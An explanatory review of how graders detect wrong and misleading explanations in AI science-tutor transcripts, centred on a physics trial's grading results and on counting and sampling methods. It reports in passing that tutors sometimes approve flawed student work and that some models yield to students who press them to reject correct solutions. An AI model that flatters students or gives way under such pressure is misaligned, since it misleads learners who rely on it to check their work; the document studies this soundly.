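# Wrong and misleading explanations by AI science tutors: how graders find them in transcripts and how often they occur

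## What an AI science tutor says and how it can be wrong

An AI tutor is a program built on a large language model that teaches a student through written or spoken conversation. A large language model is software that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and many students use these general chatbots as tutors. Others use a tutor that a university or company has set up for a particular course, usually by giving the model written instructions on how to teach and sometimes the course materials or the answer key. In annual surveys of full-time UK undergraduates, the share who reported any use of AI tools rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026, according to figures in *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), by Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues.

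Programs that teach science are older than language models. Andes, one of the first for classical physics, checked students' equations against rules written by experts and gave step-by-step hints, according to Dange, Lopez and colleagues in *aiPlato* (2026). Building such programs was laborious because developers had to anticipate every possible mistake and write a hint for it in advance, which *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes as an authoring problem. But a person had read every hint before a student saw it. A language model writes its reply on the spot, so it can respond to mistakes that developers didn't anticipate, but nobody checks the reply before the student reads it.

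aiPlato, the tutor that Dange and colleagues studied in an introductory mechanics course at the University of Texas at Arlington, is a typical modern example. Students typed or handwrote a derivation, pressed a button to get comments on each line, and could open a chat to ask for reasons. One student asked why the gravitational force inside a planet depends only on the mass closer to the centre than the point in question. The tutor answered with Newton's shell theorem, which states that a uniform spherical shell exerts no net pull on anything inside it.

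Here, a conversation is the whole exchange between one student and the tutor about one question or problem, and a message is one uninterrupted contribution by the tutor. Suppose a student has to name the forces on a ball that was thrown straight up and is still rising, ignoring the air. In this invented conversation, everything the tutor says is correct.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Student's reasoning | "Gravity pulls it down, and the force from the hand is still pushing it up. It slows down because the push gets used up." |
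| Tutor's verdict | "You have gravity right, but the push from the hand should not be on the list." |
| Tutor's explanation | "A hand can only push the ball while it touches it. After that gravity is the only force, and because it points down, it slows the ball as it rises." |
| Follow-up question | "What force acts on the ball at the very top, when its speed is zero for an instant?" |

The verdict, explanation and follow-up question make up one message, but real conversations are much longer. At Purdue University in autumn 2025, students used an AI tutor mainly to work through one mechanics problem, about an ice skater sliding down a ramp and around a vertical loop. In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor*, Hashmi and Rebello (2026) counted 5,513 messages in 221 sessions. Students wrote 2,874 of them, and the tutor wrote the rest, about twelve per session.

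### Where an error can sit

An AI science tutor can make three kinds of error. It can say something false about science, as when a chemistry tutor tells a student that a catalyst shifts an equilibrium towards the products. It can say something true but misleading, as when a tutor says that a sled "goes in a straight line for a moment" although the sled would keep going straight for much longer. It can also misjudge a student's answer, as when a biology student attributes the arctic fox's white winter coat to cold alone and the tutor replies that this is exactly right.

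The sled example is taken from a 2025 physics trial by Weijers, Wu and colleagues, *From Intuition to Understanding*, in which physics graduate students graded the conversations. The fox example is adapted from an exercise in *TutorBench* (2025), a test of tutoring skill in six subjects by Srinivasa, Che and colleagues. *TutorBench* also reports a real case in which ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to promote deeper learning, called a student's solution solid when it contained an error.

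A tutor could make each of these errors about the rising ball. It would make a false statement if it said that gravity vanishes at the top, and give a wrong verdict if it approved the student's list of forces. The harder case is a tutor that says the ball keeps rising because of the momentum (mass times velocity) that the hand gave it. A physicist would accept that sentence, but this student already imagines a push stored inside the ball, and will probably take "momentum" as the proper name for it and keep the mistake.

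### Misconceptions and concept inventories

The stored push is a misconception, meaning a stable, mistaken idea about science that many students share. Unlike a slip such as a dropped minus sign, a misconception seems to fit experience. A shopping trolley, for example, does stop when you stop pushing it. Misconceptions also tend to persist after teaching. The physicist David Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students in introductory college physics could state Newton's third law (two bodies push on each other with equal and opposite forces) at the start of the course, while fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

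Researchers look for misconceptions with a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options match common misconceptions. An item about the rising ball might offer "gravity only" alongside "gravity and an upward force that fades". If a student picks the fading force, the teacher can tell roughly what the student misunderstands, which is rarely possible from a wrong answer to a calculation. The best-known concept inventory, the Force Concept Inventory of 1992, covers Newtonian mechanics. Another, the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics, covers graphs of motion. Students often mistake these graphs for pictures of the object's path, or mistake a line's height for its slope.

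Much of the evidence about AI tutors relies on these tests. A student's wrong answer gives the conversation a definite starting point. Weijers and colleagues, for example, gave their tutor the question, the option the student had chosen, the correct option and the student's own explanation. A second test after the conversation can then measure whether the student has changed their mind. Because each item has an agreed answer, researchers can also give the test to the language model itself.

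### Why a test score is not an error rate for tutoring

That last kind of result does not measure how often a tutor is wrong. A model that scores 97% on a physics test is not necessarily wrong 3% of the time when it tutors. The tutor in the physics trial ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answered only 59% of the pre-test questions correctly. In the conversations, however, GPT-4o did not need to find the correct option because its instructions included it. The graders found a definitively wrong statement in nearly 20% of conversations, a rate that nobody could have worked out from the test score.

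A tutor makes many statements about each question, whereas a multiple-choice score counts only the letter chosen. Even a small chance of error per message adds up over a conversation. If 1% of messages contained an error, and errors were independent, about 11% of twelve-message conversations would contain at least one. At 2%, the share would be about 22%. Real errors probably cluster, since a tutor may build on its own earlier mistake, and this clustering would lower these shares somewhat.

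A model can also choose the correct multiple-choice option when its explanation is wrong. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models a 21-item inventory on relative motion that was not public at the time. They put each item to each model 30 times and read the reasoning in all 1,890 responses. One item asks how the water surface tilts in a container sliding down a rough slope. In one response, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the water would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, then misread the picture and picked the correct option. That response is scored as correct, but a student who had asked for an explanation would have received the impossible one.

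An average score also doesn't show which questions a model consistently gets wrong, and a student may need help with one of them. GPT-5.2 scored 73% on this inventory with extended reasoning off, but on an item about a drone crossing a river, seen from a moving boat, it chose the same wrong option in all 30 attempts. About 84% of first-year physics students got that item right. With reasoning on, the model's average rose to about 85%, but its score on this item stayed near zero.

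A tutor must also follow the student's reasoning, and skill at solving problems only partly helps with this. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had models solve undergraduate physics problems and then mark other solutions to them. The models marked flawless handwritten work almost exactly as the human marker did, but their marks differed more from the human's when the work contained mistakes. One student had used 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had scored about 95% on the electromagnetism problems itself, treated this as a minor slip and gave four marks out of five, while the human marker gave one. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another human might have marked differently, so part of the gap is ordinary disagreement about partial credit.

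Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer is even harder to catch. There is no measurement of this in science, and the nearest comes from school mathematics. A student asked for (−8) − (−5) may reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3, which is correct by luck. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) found in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* that Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of such cases in real student work. Because such cases are rare, it would also raise about four false alarms for each real case it caught.

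Students can also argue for a wrong answer. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) lists ways a student can press a tutor to approve a misconception, such as citing class notes or begging not to feel stupid. Apostolakis and colleagues tested the reverse in statics, the mechanics of structures at rest. They gave thirteen models correct solutions to 200 problems, along with a message from a simulated student who insisted the work was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it.

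| Model | Problems solved | Correct student work upheld under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon solve problems almost equally well, but their scores differ by twenty points when they judge the work of a student who expresses doubt. The experiment did not test neutral requests, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault rather than from the student's doubt.

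The last difference is that a student is less likely than a physicist to spot a wrong answer, because students ask about things they do not yet understand. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, sorted what students typed to GPT-5 in physics discussion sessions. They found that 52% of it asked for a procedure and another 26% asked for confirmation, in words like "Is this answer correct?" Students who ask that are relying on the tutor to check their work. Yet Apostolakis and colleagues report that at the end of a statics course at Boston University, 84% of the students surveyed agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct, though the survey measured only their confidence. In statistics, *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes convincingly worded wrong explanations that students can hardly identify. Many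 of these left out something the question required rather than stating something plainly false.

Scores on tests of tutoring skill are not error rates either. On *TutorBench*, the best model scored 56% and GPT-4o scored 36%. The test awards points for tone, examples and guiding questions as well as accuracy, and it includes only exercises on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%.

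### Current models and the models in the transcripts

As of December 2026, the leading models solve nearly all the problems in an introductory university physics course. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97% in statics. Donaldson and colleagues found that models from late 2025 scored between about 97% and 100% on undergraduate mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics, while GPT-4o had scored between 56% and 85% on a longer version of the same problem set. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on the unpublished inventory that Tufino and colleagues used, compared with 62% for the first-year students. Progress has been uneven on questions that depend on reading a picture. Stone and colleagues report that the average score on the kinematics graph test rose from 43% with GPT-4 to 84% with GPT-5, but the score on one item fell from 82% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs among the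 answer options.

Most graded tutoring transcripts come from much older models such as GPT-4o. Running a course, collecting the conversations and having experts read them takes a long time, and companies replace models quickly. Google, for example, released the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues tested and withdrew it less than four months later. The lag is similar outside science. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) analyses programming help that GPT-4o mini gave in 2024 and 2025, and the sample tutor replies in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) come from GPT-4o.

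There are exceptions, mostly in mathematics. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and flagged five (about 0.1%) as factually wrong. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested how newer chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied to students who had made mistakes. The replies passed 92% to 100% of the time on recognising that there was a mistake and 73% to 78% on locating it, but another model scored them.

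Weijers and colleagues later gave their pre-test to o3, a newer OpenAI model, which scored 83%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. Error rates from GPT-4o transcripts therefore probably overstate how often a current tutor makes a false statement about introductory physics. It is less clear whether misleading statements have declined as much. Whether the word "momentum" misleads a student depends on what that student already believes about the ball, and a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at working out what a student believes.

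## A physics trial in which experts graded the conversations

Weijers and colleagues, whose study the sled example comes from, studied whether an AI tutor that makes mistakes can still correct students' misconceptions. They randomly assigned students to talk with GPT-4o about either their own physics errors or the history of physics, and compared the two groups' scores on the Force Concept Inventory. This comparison and the graders' marks together provide some evidence about how the tutor's errors affected students.

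The idea came partly from research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who reported in 2024 that conversations with a language model durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Students in the physics trial still held many of their misconceptions about force and motion after about half a semester of teaching.

### How the trial worked

The participants were 165 undergraduates in an introductory physics course at a North American research university. They took part during their lab sessions, on a website the researchers had built, and the session lasted more than 90 minutes.

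Students began with a 35-minute pre-test of 30 new multiple-choice questions. The team wrote each one to test the same concept as a question in the Force Concept Inventory, which covers ideas such as Newton's three laws and the way forces combine. They didn't use the inventory's own questions because students who discussed those with the tutor could have remembered the answers when they took the inventory later.

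The website then took students in both groups through the questions they had missed, in random order, for up to 40 minutes. For each question, students first explained in writing why they had chosen the wrong option. Students in the treatment group then discussed the question with the tutor for three rounds and rated how helpful the conversation had been. Students in the control group instead answered a question about a historical figure in physics and discussed it with the AI for three rounds.

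Finally, everyone had 30 minutes to complete the original Force Concept Inventory. The students had taken it about two months earlier, at the start of the semester, but had never received the answers.

The researchers excluded students who failed an attention check or spent less than five minutes on the post-test. That left 141 students, 70 in the treatment group and 71 in the control group. The researchers had registered the comparison of test scores in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

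### A tutor that already had the answer

The tutor's instructions included the correct option, the details of the student's answer, and a stated goal to "very effectively persuade students to rethink and correct their misconception". The tutor had to start from familiar ideas, use simple language and relatable examples, and end every message with a question to keep the discussion going.

The errors the graders found are therefore errors in explaining a known answer. In the rising-ball problem, a tutor might have the correct answer, "gravity only", and still tell the student that gravity has cancelled the force from the hand. The tutor also never had to decide whether the student's original answer was right, so the trial provides little evidence of how often a tutor approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

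GPT-4o took the pre-test without the answers and averaged 59% over five attempts. In these attempts, it received written descriptions of the pictures, prepared by a physics PhD student on the team. When it received the pictures instead, its average fell to 49%, probably because it confused the direction and overlap of lines. Even with descriptions, it did better on questions without pictures (68%) than on questions with one picture (62%). The paper gives 27% for questions with more than one picture, but this is probably a copying error. The same number appears in the next column as that group's share of the test, and the overall average of 59% requires a score of about 40% on these questions.

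Based on these results, the researchers warned students in the consent form and the instructions to treat the AI as a fallible peer because it could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. That figure was for GPT-4o working alone, whereas the students talked to a version that was given the correct option. The warning may therefore have made them more suspicious than was warranted.

In the paper's text, the newer model that later scored 83% on the pre-test is o3, but in the caption of the results chart it is o3-mini, a smaller model. The caption is probably right, because OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) but did not release the full o3 until 16 April (OpenAI, 2025), two weeks after the paper appeared. Since o3-mini could not process images, it must have worked from the written descriptions.

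In *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics*, Reid and Galloway asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each question on the original Force Concept Inventory ten times. GPT-4o scored 69% and GPT-5.2 scored 86%. GPT-4o may have done better here than on the pre-test because the original inventory has circulated for decades and probably appeared in its training data, though the pre-test's new questions may also have been harder. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

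### What the graders found

Six physics graduate students graded the conversations. The researchers first explained the criteria to them and discussed a few hypothetical cases. They then shuffled the conversations and gave each one to a single grader, so the trial could not measure how often graders agreed. Graders saw the student's written explanation as well as the three rounds of discussion. They marked each conversation on six criteria, and the table gives the full published results.

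| Criterion | Grade | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Key concept (the idea the student needed to understand) | Explained clearly | 54.95% |
| | Touched on, without much focus | 25.26% |
| | Not addressed | 8.53% |
| | Explained inaccurately | 11.26% |
| Definitively wrong statements | None | 79.86% |
| | One | 15.70% |
| | Two | 3.41% |
| | Three | 0.68% |
| Misleading or ambiguous statements | None | 63.36% |
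| | One | 28.77% |
| | Two | 6.85% |
| | Three | 1.03% |
| Student's reception | Accepted the explanation | 86.21% |
| | Did not accept it | 7.59% |
| | Learned the concept incorrectly | 6.21% |
| Student's engagement | Especially engaged, with longer replies | 40.27% |
| | Moderately engaged, with short replies | 43.34% |
| | Noticeably disengaged | 16.38% |
| Summary of the student's reasoning in the tutor's instructions | Good | 76.52% |
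| | More confident than the student, but broadly in agreement | 19.13% |
| | Opposite of what the student said, or unrelated | 3.48% |

Roughly 20% of conversations contained a definitively wrong statement, and most of those contained only one. About 37% contained at least one misleading or ambiguous statement. (The figure in the paper's text is 36%, but the grades in its table add up to 36.65%.) This category includes statements that were only ambiguous, so the share of conversations with a statement likely to mislead the student may be somewhat lower.

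The paper's only example of a misleading statement is "the sled goes in a straight line for a moment". Weijers and colleagues introduce it as something the tutor might say, so it may not come from a transcript. They give no examples of definitively wrong statements, so readers cannot judge how serious those errors were.

The paper doesn't report how many conversations contained both wrong and misleading statements, so the share with at least one kind of error can only be given as a range. It would be about 37% if every conversation with a wrong statement also had a misleading one, and about 57% if no conversation had both.

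The results for the key concept matter most for teaching, because a slip about a side issue may do little harm. The tutor explained the key concept inaccurately in 11% of conversations, even though it had the correct answer, and never addressed it in another 9%. A student in the second group could have read three accurate messages without getting help with the original mistake, and a count of wrong statements would have missed this.

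In a focus group afterwards, the graders made comments that help explain these numbers. They said the tutor typically began with a clear message but could get sidetracked in longer exchanges, especially when students asked probing questions. It often failed to identify the student's particular misconception and instead gave a long, general explanation of the whole problem, with analogies it tended to repeat. When a student's reply hinted at a misconception, the tutor rarely asked the student to say more before explaining.

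Some of the problems may have come from the tutor's instructions, which included a summary of the student's explanation. The graders judged that 19% of these summaries sounded more confident than the student had been, and that about another 3% stated the opposite of what the student had said or something unrelated. In the paper's example, a student writes that they did not know a fact, and the summary presents that fact as the student's view. A tutor given such a summary may spend the conversation correcting a belief the student never held.

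Students were much more positive than the graders. They rated 51% of the conversations very helpful, another 40% fairly helpful, and fewer than 5% unhelpful. A conversation can contain a false statement and still help, so these ratings don't contradict the graders. But they suggest that a tutor's developers could not have found most of the errors by looking for conversations that students disliked.

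### How many conversations the percentages cover

Weijers and colleagues write that the graders analysed all 822 conversations in the treatment group, but the percentages in their table cannot come from 822 conversations. The published share of conversations with no wrong statements is 79.86%, whereas 656 out of 822 would be 79.81% and 657 would be 79.93%.

The paper doesn't mention this problem, but the percentages limit the possible totals. For the row on wrong statements, the only totals up to 822 that fit all four percentages are 293 and 586. The rows on the key concept and on engagement also fit 293 exactly. The true total is much more likely to be 293, because 586 would require all eleven counts in these three rows to be even. The remaining rows fit slightly different totals, perhaps because graders left some entries blank.

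| Criterion | Likely total | Counts, in the order of the grades above |
|---|---|---|
| Key concept | 293 | 161, 74, 25, 33 |
| Definitively wrong statements | 293 | 234, 46, 10, 2 (one conversation missing) |
| Misleading or ambiguous statements | 292 | 185, 84, 20, 3 |
| Student's reception | 290 (145 also fits) | 250, 22, 18 |
| Student's engagement | 293 | 118, 127, 48 |
| Summary of the student's reasoning | 115 (230 also fits) | 88, 22, 4 (one conversation missing) |

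The conversation missing from the row on wrong statements may have contained more than three, or the grader may have entered nothing, so 58 or 59 of the 293 conversations contained at least one wrong statement. In total, the graders marked at least 72 wrong statements and at least 133 misleading or ambiguous ones.

Elsewhere, the paper gives 822 as the total number of helpfulness ratings from students, so 822 is probably the number of conversations that took place, of which the graders' published results cover about a third. They may have graded only that many, or the table may date from before they had finished. No later version seems to have settled the question. The preprint's record lists only the version that Weijers and colleagues posted on 1 April 2025. They also presented the work that year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but the public records of the workshop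 paper contain only an abstract, without corrected counts.

The smaller total makes the error rates less precise but doesn't necessarily bias them. The researchers shuffled the conversations before grading, so the first third would be a fair sample of the whole. A rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way with 822 conversations, and closer to five with 293. The real uncertainty is larger still, because each student had about a dozen conversations, and those from the same student probably resemble each other.

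### What the students learned

Both groups scored about the same on the pre-test and improved on the post-test, but the treatment group improved about twice as much.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test score | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Post-test score | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| Normalised gain | 27.6% | 47.9% |

Normalised gain, which the physicist Richard Hake popularised in 1998, expresses improvement as a fraction of the improvement that was still possible:

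g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

A class that goes from 50% to 75%, for example, has gained half of what it could have. Applying the formula to the group averages in the table gives 23% for the control group and 46% for the treatment group. The published figures are slightly higher, probably because they average the gains of individual students.

The difference of 10.5 percentage points on the post-test is about three more correct answers out of 30. It is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), and because the researchers assigned students at random, the most likely cause is discussing the missed questions with the tutor. But the treatment group's gain from pre-test to post-test overstates the tutor's effect. The control group also gained 11 points without any physics tutoring, perhaps because the inventory was easier than the new pre-test or the students had seen it before.

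The trial also doesn't show that the benefit came from the conversation itself. Students in the treatment group spent up to 40 minutes on the physics they had got wrong, with a tutor that had the correct answers, while the control group spent that time on history. A written explanation of each correct answer might have helped as much, but no group received one.

### Did wrong explanations do any harm?

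One of the two ways the researchers looked for harm was to have graders judge how each student had received the explanation. The graders concluded that about 6% of conversations had left the student with an incorrect understanding of the concept. The tutor explained the key concept inaccurately in 11% of conversations, so at least some students seem to have received an inaccurate explanation without being misled. Weijers and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that students were thinking critically. But the graders could judge only from the students' replies, and most students were not especially engaged. A grader can hardly tell what a student now believes from a short reply such as "ok, that makes sense".

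For the second check, the researchers used the pairs of test questions to see whether the student in each graded conversation later answered the post-test question on the same concept correctly. Students did about equally well whether the tutor had explained the key concept clearly, touched on it, missed it or got it wrong. The results were similar for the other criteria, including the number of wrong statements. The researchers suggest that students benefited mainly from thinking about the concept and discussing it, rather than from absorbing the tutor's explanation.

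That may be right, but the comparison is too weak to show that errors are harmless. If the total was 293, the tutor explained the key concept inaccurately in only 33 conversations. A success rate based on 33 cases has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, so wrong explanations could have lowered students' success rate considerably without producing a statistically detectable difference.

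The researchers also assigned the tutor at random, but not its errors. According to the graders, the tutor was more likely to go wrong when students asked probing questions. Students who ask such questions may well do better on a test anyway, which could hide harm from the errors they received. If the tutor made more mistakes on difficult concepts, its errors could instead seem more harmful than they were. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly give similar students either a correct or an incorrect explanation of the same concept.

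A multiple-choice post-test may also miss some of the harm. Because the tutor had the correct answer, it could steer a student towards it while giving a bad reason. The student might then answer a similar question correctly but struggle with a problem where the reason matters. Students took the only post-test immediately after the conversations, so nobody knows whether the benefits or any false ideas lasted.

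It is also unclear whether the warning protected students, because everyone in the treatment group knew that the AI could be wrong and no group used the same tutor without being told. Students who use an ordinary chatbot may be less careful. Weijers and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate tutor might teach better, and that accuracy could matter more for students trying to get from 90% to 100% than for those in the trial, whose average scores were about 60% to 70%.

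## Choosing which conversations to grade and what to count

The 20% rate in the physics trial depends on choices Weijers and colleagues made before grading began. They used real students, shuffled the conversations, and reported the share of conversations with at least one wrong statement. If they had reported the share of messages instead, the same marks would give a rate of roughly 7%. If the conversations had been four times as long, the rate per conversation might have been about 60%.

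### Whole log or sample

Grading the whole log (the stored record of every conversation) avoids sampling error, which matters most when the tutor's mistakes are rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports five factual errors in LearnLM's messages during a UK mathematics trial. If the human tutors had checked only a random tenth of those messages, they would have had a more than 50% chance of missing all five.

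Experts rarely have time to read every conversation. At five minutes each, the 822 conversations in the physics trial would take almost 70 hours. The simplest alternative is to shuffle the conversations, as in that trial, and grade them in order until time runs out.

A random sample represents only the log it came from. The Purdue log that Hashmi and Rebello analysed covers one week of one course, and mostly one problem about an ice skater. We could learn little from that log's error rate about how the same tutor explains electric circuits.

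Graders can also target conversations that seem likely to contain errors, such as those that students complained about. This finds more errors per hour of reading, which helps when collecting examples, but the share of errors in a targeted sample is not the tutor's error rate. Complaints are also an unreliable guide to errors. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, gave students a button to dispute the marking of their practice answers. They used it on 523 of 21,769 quantitative problems (2.4%), but nobody verified that the marking was wrong. Students who believe a wrong explanation also have no reason to press the button.

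Graders can combine the two approaches if they weight the results. Suppose students complained about 100 of 1,000 conversations. Graders read 50 conversations with complaints and find errors in 20, then read 50 without complaints and find errors in 5. They have found errors in 25% of the conversations they read. But conversations with complaints make up only a tenth of the log, so weighting each group by its share gives an estimate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13% for the whole log.

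### Real students or stand-ins

Conversations with real students show how often errors occur in normal use, but a new tutor has none, and some important situations are rare. So developers also use people who play students, or language models that simulate them. A physicist playing a student can hold on to a chosen misconception and ask awkward questions about it. But the resulting error rate depends on which misconceptions the physicist chose, and someone who knows the answer may write more precisely than a confused beginner.

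Simulated students cost little and let researchers put several tutors in exactly the same situation, but they don't behave much like real students. There is no comparison in science. In mathematics, *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle-school students in online tutoring. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven, even when given a real conversation as an example. Models that were only told to act like students also gave too many correct answers. When a real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same mistake only about 2% of the time. Training a smaller model on real conversations made its style more realistic, but it still rarely reproduced the students' mistakes.

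*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that unrealistic student misconceptions and language can bias a tutor's score. The bias probably lowers measured error rates, because a tutor has an easier job with a student who writes full sentences and is usually right than with one who types "so it stops?" and leaves the tutor to guess the meaning.

### Statement, message or conversation

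A rate per conversation measures the share of students' discussions that contained an error, but it depends heavily on how long the discussions were. Conversations in the physics trial stopped after three rounds. *Analyzing Undergraduate Problem-Solving in Physics Through Interaction With an AI Chatbot* (Hashmi and Rebello, 2025) found that students in another physics course typically asked five or six questions while working on a problem about a human cannonball. The ice-skater conversations had about twelve tutor messages each.

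A single label per conversation also doesn't show how many errors there were. The labelling instructions in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz questions, call for one verdict, correct or incorrect, on everything the chatbot wrote in a conversation, so one slip gets the same label as five serious errors. The graders in the physics trial instead recorded the number of wrong statements.

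An error rate per message is less sensitive to the length of the conversation, but it depends on how much the tutor writes in each message. A rate per statement corrects for message length, but a tutor can lower it by adding obviously true statements. If one tutor makes four statements and gets one wrong, and another makes twenty and gets two wrong, the second has the lower rate (10% instead of 25%), but its student has read twice as many errors.

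The safest approach is to mark individual statements and record which message, conversation and student each belongs to. Anyone can then calculate error rates per message, conversation or student. A single label per conversation would not show how many statements were wrong.

Graders also need to read more than the unit they are counting. When Hashmi and Rebello had a language model label student messages, they tried giving it zero, two, four or eight previous messages as context. Four was the smallest number that produced consistent labels for messages such as "yes". A tutor's message such as "exactly, and that's why it stops" is just as hard to judge without the messages before it.

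### Splitting a message into statements

The most detailed rules for splitting text into claims come from automated fact-checking, not science tutoring. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method in which a language model first removes text that can't be checked, such as encouragement. The model then works out what ambiguous words refer to, and finally splits each sentence into claims that make sense on their own.

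A grader might split this invented message about the rising ball into parts: "You're close! After the ball leaves your hand, gravity is the only force on it, so it slows down as it rises. At the top, its speed and acceleration are both zero. Can you picture that?"

| Tutor's words | Checkable statement | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "You're close!" | None about science; this is a verdict on the student's answer | Assess separately |
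| "gravity is the only force on it" | After release, and ignoring the air, gravity is the only force on the ball | Correct |
| "so it slows down as it rises" | Gravity makes the ball slow down as it rises | Correct |
| "its speed [is] zero" | At the top, the ball's speed is zero | Correct |
| "[its] acceleration [is] zero" | At the top, the ball's acceleration is zero | Wrong: it is still about 9.8 m/s² downwards |
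| "Can you picture that?" | None | Not counted |

One of the four statements is wrong, so the error rate is 25% per statement. But the splitting rules in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), another paper on checking AI answers, would keep "speed and acceleration are both zero" together because the same description applies to both. The message would then have three statements and an error rate of 33%. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end, since even "California banned plastic bags" contains the claim that California exists. For grading a tutor, a sensible rule is to split a sentence only when one part could be true and another false.

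When a grader extracts an explanation, the statement has to include the reason as well as the outcome. If a tutor says that the ball slows down because the push from the hand fades, a grader who extracts only "the ball slows down" will mark it as correct and miss the false reason.

Some fact-checking methods ignore questions, but tutors ask many of them, and a question can contain an error. One of the five LearnLM drafts that human tutors flagged read, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The human tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another flagged draft contained the Chinese word for "triangle", a language error that a count of only false statements would exclude.

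Graders should also keep ambiguous sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson's method discards a sentence if readers could not agree on its meaning, which makes sense for fact-checking, but in tutoring that sentence may be the one that misleads the student.

A language model can probably do much of the work of splitting tutors' messages into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and the model had missed three others. Those answers were self-contained, however, and a tutor's messages depend more on earlier messages.

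### Converting between messages and conversations

If a share p of messages contain an error, a message is free of errors with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, all k messages in a conversation are free of errors with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of conversations with at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The physics trial allows a rough check of this formula. The graders marked at least 72 wrong statements and 133 misleading or ambiguous ones, or about 0.25 and 0.46 per conversation. The 822 conversations had 2,395 rounds. With one tutor message per round, that is 2.9 messages per conversation, and roughly 0.08 wrong and 0.16 misleading or ambiguous statements per message.

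If no message contained two errors of the same kind, these averages are also the shares of messages with each kind of error. The formula then predicts wrong statements in about 23% of conversations and misleading ones in about 39%, slightly more than the 20% and 37% the graders found. This suggests that errors clustered somewhat, with several in the same message or conversation.

The published 20% works out to about 7% of messages containing a wrong statement. At that rate, 37% of six-message conversations and 60% of twelve-message conversations would contain at least one. These figures are only illustrations because they assume that later messages are as reliable as earlier ones, and the graders' comments about the tutor getting sidetracked suggest that later messages are less reliable.

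Experiments outside tutoring also cast doubt on the assumption that errors in a conversation are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers over many messages and inserted errors into the models' earlier answers. The models made more new errors when more had been inserted, except for models that reason at length before answering. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes in a chat, by either the model or the user, can steer a model away from an answer it would otherwise give confidently. Students who talk to a tutor about a misconception introduce such a mistake at the start.

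When errors cluster in the same conversations, the formula overstates the share of conversations affected. But if a tutor becomes less reliable as a conversation continues, a per-message error rate measured in short conversations will understate the rate in long ones.

Combining two kinds of error raises a similar problem. The share of conversations in the physics trial with at least one wrong or misleading statement was not published, but it lies between about 37% and 57%. If the two kinds occurred independently, it would be 1 − 0.80 × 0.63, or about 50%. The true figure is probably lower, because a difficult question is likely to produce both kinds in the same conversation. The exact share could be counted from the graders' original marks.

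### How many conversations are enough

A sample gives only an estimate of the true rate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precise it is. If researchers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for a rate p from n independent cases:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 20%, the interval is about 15% to 25% with 293 conversations and 17% to 23% with 822. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many conversations.

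The formula works badly for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. If graders find an error in one of 20 conversations, the formula gives an interval from −5% to 15%, even though an error rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 1% to 24%.

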